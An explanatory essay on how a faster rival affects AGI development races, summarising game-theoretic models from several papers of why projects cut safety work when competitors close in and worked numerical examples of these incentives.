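# How a Faster Rival Changes the Race to AGI and the Incentives of a Secret Project

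## What does it mean for one AGI project to overtake another?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A project is any company, laboratory or state programme that is trying to build it. Projects differ in how far they have come and how fast they are moving, so the one in front today may not be the first to build AGI. When a faster rival is catching up, a project has a reason to hurry, and one obvious way to save time is to do less of the work that makes its AI safe. Many writers on AI risk expect projects to do this.

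### Where the finish line is

Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten equally weighted domains, such as reasoning, memory and mathematics, and scored AI systems from 0% to 100% on tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a higher standard, requiring a system that is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition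 is not general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

This quarrel stopped being purely academic in September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its new model GPT-6 Astra. Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that AI became AGI several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to do so by others. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no generally accepted test could settle the matter.

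In a race to AGI, the prize matters more than whether a system is called AGI. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the finish line can be any AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. A race for that advantage could continue long after several companies had announced AGI.

### Position, speed and secrecy

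The leader is the project currently ahead, and the laggard is the one currently behind, regardless of which is moving faster. The lead is the distance between them, measured in capability or in months. A project's position is how capable it is, and its speed is how much capability it gains each month. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's best tested model at 57% in 2025, up 30 points from 2023, so OpenAI's position was 57% and its speed was a little over one point a month.

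A laggard can be faster for ordinary reasons, such as having more money or chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, and that a laggard can train its own model on answers from the leader's model. But the leader may have the advantage if AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). A leader with better automated AI researchers could then widen its lead.

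Overtaking can refer to the moment when a lagging project becomes more capable than the leader or the moment when it reaches AGI first. A rival that passes the leader and then stalls has alarmed the leader but has not beaten it to AGI.

Percentages make overtaking easier to discuss, but each percentage point doesn't necessarily take the same amount of work. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and one missing ability like that could take longer to build than everything before it.

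A secret project hides its progress, or its existence, from rivals and the public. Most real cases lie between full secrecy and full openness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A project can publish its science but keep its code private, or describe its safety methods but not what its best system can do. OpenAI is hardly a hidden company, but it used an internal model to produce the solution it proposed in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society noted that, by OpenAI's account, this model was more capable than the Astra model it had just released. A rival that judged OpenAI by its products would therefore have underestimated its progress.

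### Why first place might matter, and why safety takes time

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, first would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He also argues that authoritarian states could use it for conquest. A company that is overtaken could lose customers and investors. Whether AGI would let one project dominate the rest is disputed, but a project that believes it would has reason to fear being overtaken.

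Safety work includes testing a system for dangerous behaviour, monitoring it in use, and alignment, which means getting an AI to act as its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, explains that this work slows a project down because developers have to write extra code, do extra testing, and cannot always take the fastest route. Similarly, engineers check a space probe at great length before launch because nobody can fix it afterwards.

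A project a year ahead of everyone else can spend several months on safety tests and still finish first, which is why Aschenbrenner holds that every month of lead matters for safety as well as for power. A smaller lead leaves less time for tests. Bostrom writes that in a tight enough race, winning may be incompatible with any safety method that causes delay.

### The argument and where it can fail

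The usual argument runs as follows.

1. Coming second is very costly.
2. A faster rival may overtake a slow project.
3. Less safety work means more speed.
4. So a project that sees a faster rival coming will cut its safety work.

This is a prediction about what projects will do, and someone can accept it while thinking that racing is foolish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine and reject a separate claim, that projects ought to race.

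Every step is open to doubt. Coming second may be bearable: if the winner cannot keep others down, the loser arrives some months later with a similar system and carries on. Nor is it certain that the faster rival will overtake anyone. Its speed may not last, since the remaining problems may be harder than the ones it has solved, and the two projects might agree to slow down. (A mistaken fear can do the same work as a justified one, though. A leader that wrongly believes a rival is gaining has the same reason to hurry.)

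The trade-off between safety and speed is less certain than it seems. In *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests that if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, safety and capability may support each other, and customers may prefer careful firms. Moving safety testers to other jobs also won't speed up a project much if it is short of chips.

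Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion may be too strong, because a winner has to live with the AI it has built. A project that spends nothing on safety could win control of a world that its own AI then wrecks. *Superintelligence 28* notes that a project would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something worth having. On this view, competition reduces safety below the level the competitors themselves would like, but not necessarily to zero. A threatened project also has other options, such as raising more money or seeking a deal with the rival.

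### An example with two projects

Suppose Project A is 70% of the way to AGI. It could advance 3 percentage points a month if it put all its effort into capability, but it spends a third of its effort on safety and so advances 2. Rival B is 50% of the way there and advances 5 points a month.

A is 70% of the way to AGI and advances 2 points a month. B is 50% of the way and advances 5 points a month. B therefore closes the 20-point gap by 3 points a month and passes A after about 6.7 months (20 divided by 3), when both are at roughly 83%. B finishes in month 10 and A in month 15. Although A is ahead today, the race is decided by who finishes first, and A is on course to finish five months after B.

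| Month | A, with safety work | B | A, with no safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| 6.7 | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 100% | finished | finished |

A can at best tie with B by cutting safety work. If it drops all of that work immediately, it advances 3 points a month and finishes in month 10, at the same time as B. If it halves the work, it finishes in month 12, two months after B and with a less safe system than planned. If it keeps to its plan until B passes it and only then drops all safety work, it finishes just after month 12. A project that watches only its rival's position will therefore notice the threat too late to catch up by cutting safety work.

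B's speed determines whether cutting safety work can help A win. Below about 3.3 points a month, B would need more than 15 months, and A would win without changing its plans. Above 5 points a month, B wins however much safety work A cuts. The usual argument applies fully only between these two speeds. For example, at 4 points a month B would finish in month 12.5, and A could stay ahead by cutting its safety work from a third of its effort to just under a fifth.

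The calculations assume that speeds are steady, luck plays no part, and A knows exactly how B is doing. None of these assumptions holds for real projects, and when luck plays some part, even a project that is behind by these calculations could win.

### Nash equilibrium and enmity

A's best choice also depends on how B responds. Suppose two bakeries on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. If only one closes, it loses customers to the other, so both stay open and work an extra day for the same total trade. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, though the result can be bad for everyone.

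Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that supporters of racing see AGI in the same way. In their illustration, each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each side earns more points by racing, whether the other side holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 points each instead of 3.

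Projects may get there gradually. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which contains the best-known formal model of the race, describes a race in which each team reduces its safety a little, then a little more, as the others do the same. Something similar could happen to A and B. Suppose B also does some safety work. A drops all of its own to draw level, and B responds by cutting just enough to advance 5.5 points a month and finish in about month 9. A has no safety work left to cut, so B still wins, and both systems are more dangerous than before.

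How far a project will go to win depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Their scale runs from 0, where a project does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two hospitals looking for the same cure would be close to 0, since the patients recover either way, while two states that each expect the other to use AGI to conquer them would be close to 1.

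Enmity can reverse A's decision even when all the risks stay the same. Suppose A's AI, built with no safety work, has a 50% chance of working without a disaster, and B's has a 90% chance. Count A's own success as worth 1 to A and a disaster as worth 0, so that winning without safety work is worth 0.5 to A on average. At enmity 0, a win for B is worth 0.9 to A, so A should keep up its safety work and let B finish first. At enmity 1, a win for B is worth nothing to A, so A would rather skip safety work and try to win. A's preference switches at an enmity of about 0.44.

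## Why would a project cut safety work when a rival closes in?

Finishing dates show when a project could win by cutting safety work, but how much it would choose to cut depends on what it stands to lose and how its rival would respond. Armstrong and colleagues built a model in 2013 to work this out, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

### How the lead sets the safety level

Each project in the model has a capability, c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability as how quickly a project could develop the AI without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Each project then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster if the project wins. Safety slows a project down, so its score is c − s, and the project with the highest score builds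 its AI first.

For example, a project with capability 1.2 and safety level 0.5 scores 0.7 and loses to a project with capability 1 and safety level 0.2, which scores 0.8. The less capable project wins by taking more risk, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

On the scale used earlier, a project's own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. On average, winning with safety level s is therefore worth s, and losing to a rival with safety level s is worth (1 − e)s. The loser's own safety level does not affect the outcome, because only the winner's AI can cause the disaster.

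Now suppose that the projects know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage in capability Δ (delta). The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. How safe that is depends on when the rival would find it worthwhile to overtake:

1. If the leader's safety level is s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
2. If the rival goes just below that level and wins, its victory is worth about s − Δ to it.
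3. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth (1 − e)s to it.
4. So the rival overtakes when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s greater than Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. This is the most safety it can choose without letting the rival overtake it, and choosing less would add risk without any benefit, because it is already winning.

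| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

In the top row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2. That gamble would probably fail, but at enmity 1 the rival gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would rather have a chance of just under 20% than none. At enmity 0.5 the rival has something to lose, because it would get half the value of the leader's success. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to 0.6 before the gamble becomes attractive.

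Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, a promise by AI firms to give a large part of any enormous profit to good causes. Such a clause can lower enmity even if the firms become no friendlier. If two firms with enmity 1 each pledged half of the prize to causes that both value as much as their own profit, their effective enmity would fall to 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, this would cut the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%.

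### Closeness and speed

The leader cuts its safety work because the rival is close, regardless of how fast the rival is improving, since the formula Δ/e contains only the lead and the enmity. When a rival cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster at enmity 1 rises from 70% to 90%, whether that took a month or five years. A rival that is improving very fast but will still finish far behind creates no pressure, because a leader whose lead is at least as large as e can maintain full safety. A rival that far behind may also give up.

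The model measures closeness by capability, meaning how soon each project could finish if it took no precautions, rather than by the gap an observer would see today. Project A in the earlier example was 20 percentage points ahead of Project B, but with no safety work it would have finished in month 10, the same month as B. If B was also doing no safety work, the two projects had equal capability in the model and A had no lead. A rival's speed therefore matters a great deal, because it helps determine how close the finish will be.

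In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly find that two states racing to build superintelligence are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level.

The number of projects matters for the same reason. Armstrong and colleagues draw each project's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, and work out the average chance of disaster. With enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 1, their formula gives 67% for two projects and 83% for five, since the top two are usually closer together when there are more of them. If the maximum is 2, the figure for two projects falls to 42%. The gaps in capability are then larger, while the most that a project can gain by skimping on safety stays the same. (These results assume that everyone can see everyone's capability, and hidden information changes them.)

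### Splitting an industry into more firms

In the Armstrong model, an extra project brings its own capability, but real AI firms also compete for the same chips and researchers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of what the economists call doom but delays the firm's arrival.

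One finding is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. A single firm that owned the whole pool would hurry only to enjoy the benefits of AGI sooner. If two rivals split the pool, each also has a reason to hurry so that it can reach AGI before the other. If both hurry equally, neither improves its chance of winning, but both do less safety work.

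In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk of doom is high enough to make the expected value negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article suggests that this helps explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about advanced AI and call for regulation while spending billions of dollars on building it.

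When every firm gets more money or chips, AGI always arrives sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous. Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, since that depends on how likely doom is and how much safety work lowers that likelihood.

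*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces the fixed pool with a model in which each laboratory keeps its own computing power when others join. The labs choose how much of it to spend on making AI more capable, and each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Labs spend 11% of their computing power on this research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%.

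These percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures, but it may reverse if each additional lab adds its own full risk to the total. Each lab may then race less hard as the number of labs grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

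### Why project leaders might deploy at an expected loss

A company that isn't sure whether a copper mine will be profitable can wait to see what happens to the price of copper. Waiting is valuable because the company can still dig later, but can't get its money back once it has dug. Economists call this chance to wait a real option, and it is worth more when the company could lose more. On this view, a dangerous technology should make its developers patient, especially if more research would make it safer.

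Competition makes waiting less attractive because the rival may take the prize in the meantime. A firm may then choose preemption, acting early to stop a rival from acting first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a disaster, however large, won't hold both sides back if the disaster would strike both whoever causes it.

Suppose that a working AGI is worth 50 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10 and carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 200. A side that deploys first can expect to gain 40 from the AGI (80% of 50), lose 40 from the risk of disaster (20% of 200), and spend 10 on deployment, for a net loss of 10. If it waits and the rival deploys, it gains nothing and faces the same risk of disaster, so it can expect to lose 40. A side that expects its rival to deploy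 is therefore better off deploying first, even though it expects a loss either way.

| What happens | Expected result if a disaster costs 200 | Expected result if a disaster costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| This side deploys first | −10 | −50 |
| The rival deploys first | −40 | −80 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the harm from a disaster makes going first and going second much worse, but the difference between them is still 30. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If the prize is V, the cost of deployment is I, the harm from a disaster is D, and the AI works with probability π, going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I and going second is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, which is 12.5 in the example.

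Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the suicide region. If the loss from a disaster, D, is 400 instead of 200, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower limit doesn't change. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which both sides would rush into a deployment they expect to regret.

In Tan's race, a project that holds back still suffers the disaster if the rival's AI fails. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds back from a first strike can expect peace to continue, so the prospect of a terrible war is a reason to hold back.

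The argument's main weakness is in the bottom row of the table. Both sides would be better off if nobody deployed, and the size of the disaster would then matter very much. Tan excludes this possibility by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the project doesn't. He also assumes that the rival's AI would be just as dangerous. But a rival that needed another year would have another year for safety research, which makes AI safer in Tan's model.

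How close the rival is therefore matters here too. Tan accepts that a project could go back to weighing the risks normally if it had reliable evidence that its rival could not deploy for a long time.

In the Armstrong model, a disaster also hurts everyone, but there the danger restrains the rival. To overtake a more capable leader, the rival would have to build a riskier AI than the leader's, and beyond a certain point it would rather lose. In Tan's model, the risk is the same whoever wins, so neither side has this reason to stop.

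### What if there is more than one winner?

Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Tan all describe a race with one winner. A project has less reason to take risks if coming second is bearable, as Tan's formula shows. If the side that goes second gets a quarter of the prize, the prize value at which a side would rush to deploy doubles from 12.5 to 25. If the sides share the prize equally, going first has no advantage.

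Gan studies the cases between these extremes. In his main case, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. The race is only moderately decisive because customers can still switch to a later model. Decisiveness is how surely a small advantage in performance wins the race. When it is low, luck matters more. Halving decisiveness lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If speed has no effect on who wins, the probability falls to 12%.

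Competition for the prize is a large part of the pressure in Gan's model, but its share depends on the order in which Gan removes two causes: competition and labs' disregard for much of the danger they create. Removing competition first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing labs and labs that follow a common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, competition explains only 39% of the gap. The two causes strengthen each other because a lab that ignores most of the danger will take larger risks for the same prize.

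Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that the race has a single winner. In their model, two firms earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and a disaster is possible only while the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

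When the risk is low, the firms race because neither can trust the other to hold back. At intermediate risk, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer in a firm's interest. In one numerical example, the intermediate range is a disaster rate between 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

This seems to contradict Tan, in whose model a larger disaster doesn't make any project hold back, but the two models differ in what a pause achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most advanced system, so a leader that slows down lets safety knowledge catch up and makes itself safer, even if its rival keeps going. In Tan's model, waiting changes who deploys the AI but not how dangerous it is.

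Which is closer to reality depends partly on how far behind the rival is. A leader can slow down to reduce the danger, but only briefly if its rival is close behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even high risk may not restrain the leader. If safety knowledge is far behind at the start, the leader may race forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for that knowledge to catch up.

### Does safety work always cost speed?

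In the Armstrong model, every increase in safety lowers a project's score by the same amount. This is a strong assumption if, as Brundage suggested, some safety work also makes a system more useful. A company that cut this work to get ahead might end up with a product nobody wanted, or engineers who spent their time correcting its mistakes.

A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the first 0.4 of safety doesn't slow a project down, because the project needs it to build anything that works well. No project would then go below 0.4, since it would gain no speed by doing so. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity 1, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.5, because a rival that cut its own safety to 0.4 would only draw level. The chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 90%.

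The project would still face pressure to cut safety work above 0.4. This includes much of the work that people worry about, such as a three-month search for a rare but catastrophic behaviour that customers may never see. A close rival gives a project little reason to cut safety work that improves its product, but a strong reason to cut work that only delays it. The usual argument is therefore more convincing for such work than for safety work as a whole.

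Projects might also use extra safety as a reason to go faster. In Gan's main case, every lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety. When he raises this to 25%, the labs increase the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all the computing power they have left. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall further if the labs kept to their old speed. The labs also speed up when safety research becomes 25% more productive, so the risk falls to 66% instead of the 63% it would reach at their old speed.

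Fudenberg and Koh leave out the trade-off between safety and capability work, because firms in their model can't affect how fast safety knowledge advances. Firms can still develop capabilities faster than safety knowledge grows. A project could therefore become more dangerous as a rival closed in, even if it moved no one from safety to capability work, by releasing stronger systems before anyone understood them.

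### What if the projects misjudge the risk?

In the Armstrong model, each project knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. Real projects have to guess, and their guesses can change the kind of game they are playing.

The two bakeries that both opened on Sundays were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a high enough risk of doom turns the race into a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if they can rely on the other to join in.

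According to the essay, if one side has paused, the other gains by building AI only when its chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of doom times how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of doom. Each side wants to build regardless of what the other does when the risk is below 10%, but would rather pause if the other did when the risk is higher.

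But if the other side is building, pausing is still worse than building, for the reason Tan gives. The two arguments are compatible, since Tan explains why it is hard to stop alone and the stag hunt shows why two sides that trusted each other might stop together.

Roussel and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about states, which in their model choose between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the Armstrong model, a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster but never worse. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to harm a state far more than winning could benefit it, and find that pausing can then serve the state's own interests. They stress that what matters is the risk governments perceive. RAND, an American research organisation, also weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks in its model, and suggests that incentives will continue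 to favour faster development.

AI researchers disagree about these risks. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the researchers are close to evenly split on which game the projects are playing.

Some company leaders appear to see the race as a stag hunt, in which each would prefer to pause if the others did. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would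 do. But the worry about enforcement could be enough to keep a race going. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms have too little confidence that a rival would ever stop, they all continue until disaster strikes.

A project can also misjudge how safe it is compared with its rival. If both projects believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a project in Tan's race believes its own AI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 70%. It would then expect letting the rival go first to raise the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. If it would lose 200 points in a disaster, this adds 20 points to the expected benefit of deploying first. If it would lose 400, this adds 40. Fear of a disaster therefore gives such a project more reason to hurry.

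## When does a rival's speed slow a project down?

A faster rival gives a project a reason to hurry only while hurrying could change who wins. In the earlier example, cutting safety work could win the race for Project A only if Project B advanced between about 3.3 and 5 points a month. If B advances 8 points a month, it finishes in just over six months. A needs ten months even with no safety work, so it gains nothing by cutting that work.

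Luck blurs these limits. Suppose that breakthroughs and setbacks can shift the gap between the two finishing dates by several months in either direction. (The figures below treat that gap as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of four months.)

| B's speed (points a month) | B's expected finish | A's chance of winning with its safety work | A's chance with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | month 16.7 | 66% | 95% |
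| 4 | month 12.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | month 10 | 11% | 50% |
| 8 | month 6.3 | 1% | 17% |
| 20 | month 2.5 | 0.1% | 3% |

A is most tempted to drop all safety work when the finish will be close. Doing so raises its chance of winning by almost 50 percentage points when B's speed is 4, but by only 16 points when B's speed is 8 and 3 points when it is 20.

Even a weak temptation to cut safety may sway a project that loses nothing by giving in. In the Armstrong model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a project that is certain to lose has no reason to care about its own safety level. But real projects also have to pay for their research, and a project that expects to lose may not want to keep paying.

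### The discouragement effect

Economists have studied this problem in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and the others may get nothing. A competitor with little chance of winning tends to reduce its effort or give up, which economists call the discouragement effect.

It can be surprisingly strong. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe two firms that pay a fixed cost for as long as they keep their laboratories open. A firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if both stayed until the end, both would expect a loss. Under these conditions, a firm that starts even slightly late should give up immediately, although it could still get lucky and win. The reasoning runs backwards from the later part of the race:

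1. The firm that started first always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where carrying on is profitable even against a rival.
2. From then on it will not quit, and the other firm, which still expects a loss, has to.
3. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter saves its money by quitting at the beginning.

The leader then faces no competitive pressure. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rivals. If a rival does affect the winner, it does so only in the opening stage.

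These results are a poor guide to AGI if the prize is large enough. The late starter quits because the two firms can't both expect to profit. If both could, neither would have a reason to quit. A company that expects AGI to be worth trillions of dollars may be willing to pay for a small chance of winning, and so may a government that thinks its survival depends on AGI.

### Why a laggard keeps going

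A laggard also stays in the race if one lucky step could put it ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues show this in a two-stage model, where a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can start work on the patentable design. If the less experienced firm makes that discovery first, its rival may quit. The laggard keeps going because it could become the favourite. If it could only win from behind, it might quit even with a chance almost as good as the leader's.

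A follower can also catch up if the leader is slow to notice what the follower is doing. In another version of the model, each firm can advance by zero, one or two steps in each period, and learns only afterwards what its rival did. Suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 1, and taking two steps in one period costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If they finish in the same period, each has an even chance of getting the patent.

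The follower would sprint and force a tie if it knew the leader would take the cheaper single step, but would quit if it knew the leader would sprint, making the leader's sprint unnecessary. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, both sprint 40% of the time; otherwise, the leader takes a single step and the follower gives up. A follower two steps behind always quits, and the leader goes back to single steps.

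Firms in this model can choose from only a few speeds. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) let firms choose any level of effort in a race with a research stage and a development stage. The leader works harder than the follower. If the follower catches up, both work harder still, because the leader now has more to lose and the follower has more to gain. In the simulations, a firm that fell behind never increased its effort, though Grossman and Shapiro constructed a special case in which it does. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) also found that effort rises as the gap narrows.

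A very fast rival might therefore make a project hurry at first and then discourage it. At 8 points a month, B would catch up with A after a little over three months. If A responded only to the current gap, it would work hardest at about that time and become discouraged as B pulled away. A project that looked further ahead might give up before B caught up.

But effort in these models means spending on research, and none of them includes a choice about safety. A discouraged project does less research, but it doesn't necessarily do the remaining research more carefully.

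A project that is losing might well do the opposite. In American football, a team that is about to lose may throw a very long "Hail Mary" pass, because a small chance of scoring is better than none. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies a contest in which each competitor can make steady progress or take a gamble that could move it forwards or backwards. The follower always gambles while it stays in the contest, even if gambling yields less progress on average than steady work. It quits once it is too far behind, but stays in longer when the prize is larger.

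The leader usually plays safe when the gamble is poor. If the gamble gives slightly more progress on average than steady work, the leader may also take it when the follower is close to quitting, to try to force the follower out. A gamble in Liu's contest can harm only the position of the competitor who takes it, whereas a gamble with advanced AI could harm everyone.

### Catching up can make a race safer

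*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance, so the laggard may catch up with the leader or pass it. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or it can deploy a version of the technology that it already knows how to build. A more powerful version improves the state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. More knowledge makes a version of the same power safer to deploy, and enough knowledge removes the danger entirely. If an attempt neither wins nor causes a disaster, the race continues.

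In a simplified example, the laggard has one attempt. Each outcome is worth the same as in the Armstrong model, and e is again enmity. If the laggard waits, the leader wins. If the laggard deploys, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise the leader wins. Deploying is better than waiting when e is greater than d/(w + d).

| Laggard's position | Chance that its attempt wins | Chance that it causes a disaster | Deploys if enmity is above |
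|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 2% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Behind, but capable | 30% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Level with the leader | 30% | 1% | 0.06 |

(The last figure assumes that a state level with its rival would win half the time if it waited.)

At an enmity of 0.5, a laggard that is far behind waits, because its attempt would probably fail and might cause a disaster. A capable laggard deploys and accepts a 10% risk of disaster. If it catches up, it still deploys, but its better understanding of the technology lowers the risk to 1%. It could use that understanding to build a stronger version with the old 10% risk, but it wouldn't if that version were only slightly more likely to win.

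At an enmity of 0.2, by contrast, the capable laggard waits until it is level before deploying, so catching up raises the danger of its attempt from zero to 1%. Stafford and colleagues reach the same two conclusions in the full model. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. When they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

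A capable laggard can also make the leader less careful. A leader that expects the laggard to attempt something reckless may deploy early to end the race before that happens.

In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a rival that catches up never makes the race safer, because the more capable project is certain to win if both are equally careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the project that is behind can still win by luck, and progress makes a technology of the same power safer to use. Their result is therefore most relevant to a project that could deploy something dangerous today but would know how to make it safer next year.

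Safety research can backfire for a related reason. Suppose researchers cut the danger of the capable laggard's attempt from 10% to 5%. The minimum enmity at which the laggard deploys then falls from 0.25 to 0.14. A laggard with an enmity of 0.2, which would have waited before, now deploys, and the danger rises from zero to 5%. This is called risk compensation, and drivers do the same thing when they go faster because they are wearing a seat belt. It matters most when the competitors are holding back from the riskiest versions. If they would deploy those versions anyway, making the versions safer lowers the risk.

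The model takes each side's learning speed as given and includes no cost of staying in the race. It can therefore explain why a side that is behind would wait before deploying AI, but not why that side would spend less on research.

### What a long lead allows

A project that is far enough ahead can slow down without losing. If B advances 8 points a month, it finishes almost nine months before A would under A's original plan. B could spend most of that time on testing and still finish first. If A dropped all its safety work, B would have just under four months to spare.

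A leader with time to spare may not slow down. Grossman and Shapiro describe two opposing effects on a firm that has just taken the lead. The firm can relax because its rival is less of a threat, but further effort is also more worthwhile because the firm is closer to the prize. In most of the simulations where the follower stayed in the race, the leader sped up. After the follower had quit, the leader was more likely to speed up if it placed a high value on getting the prize soon.

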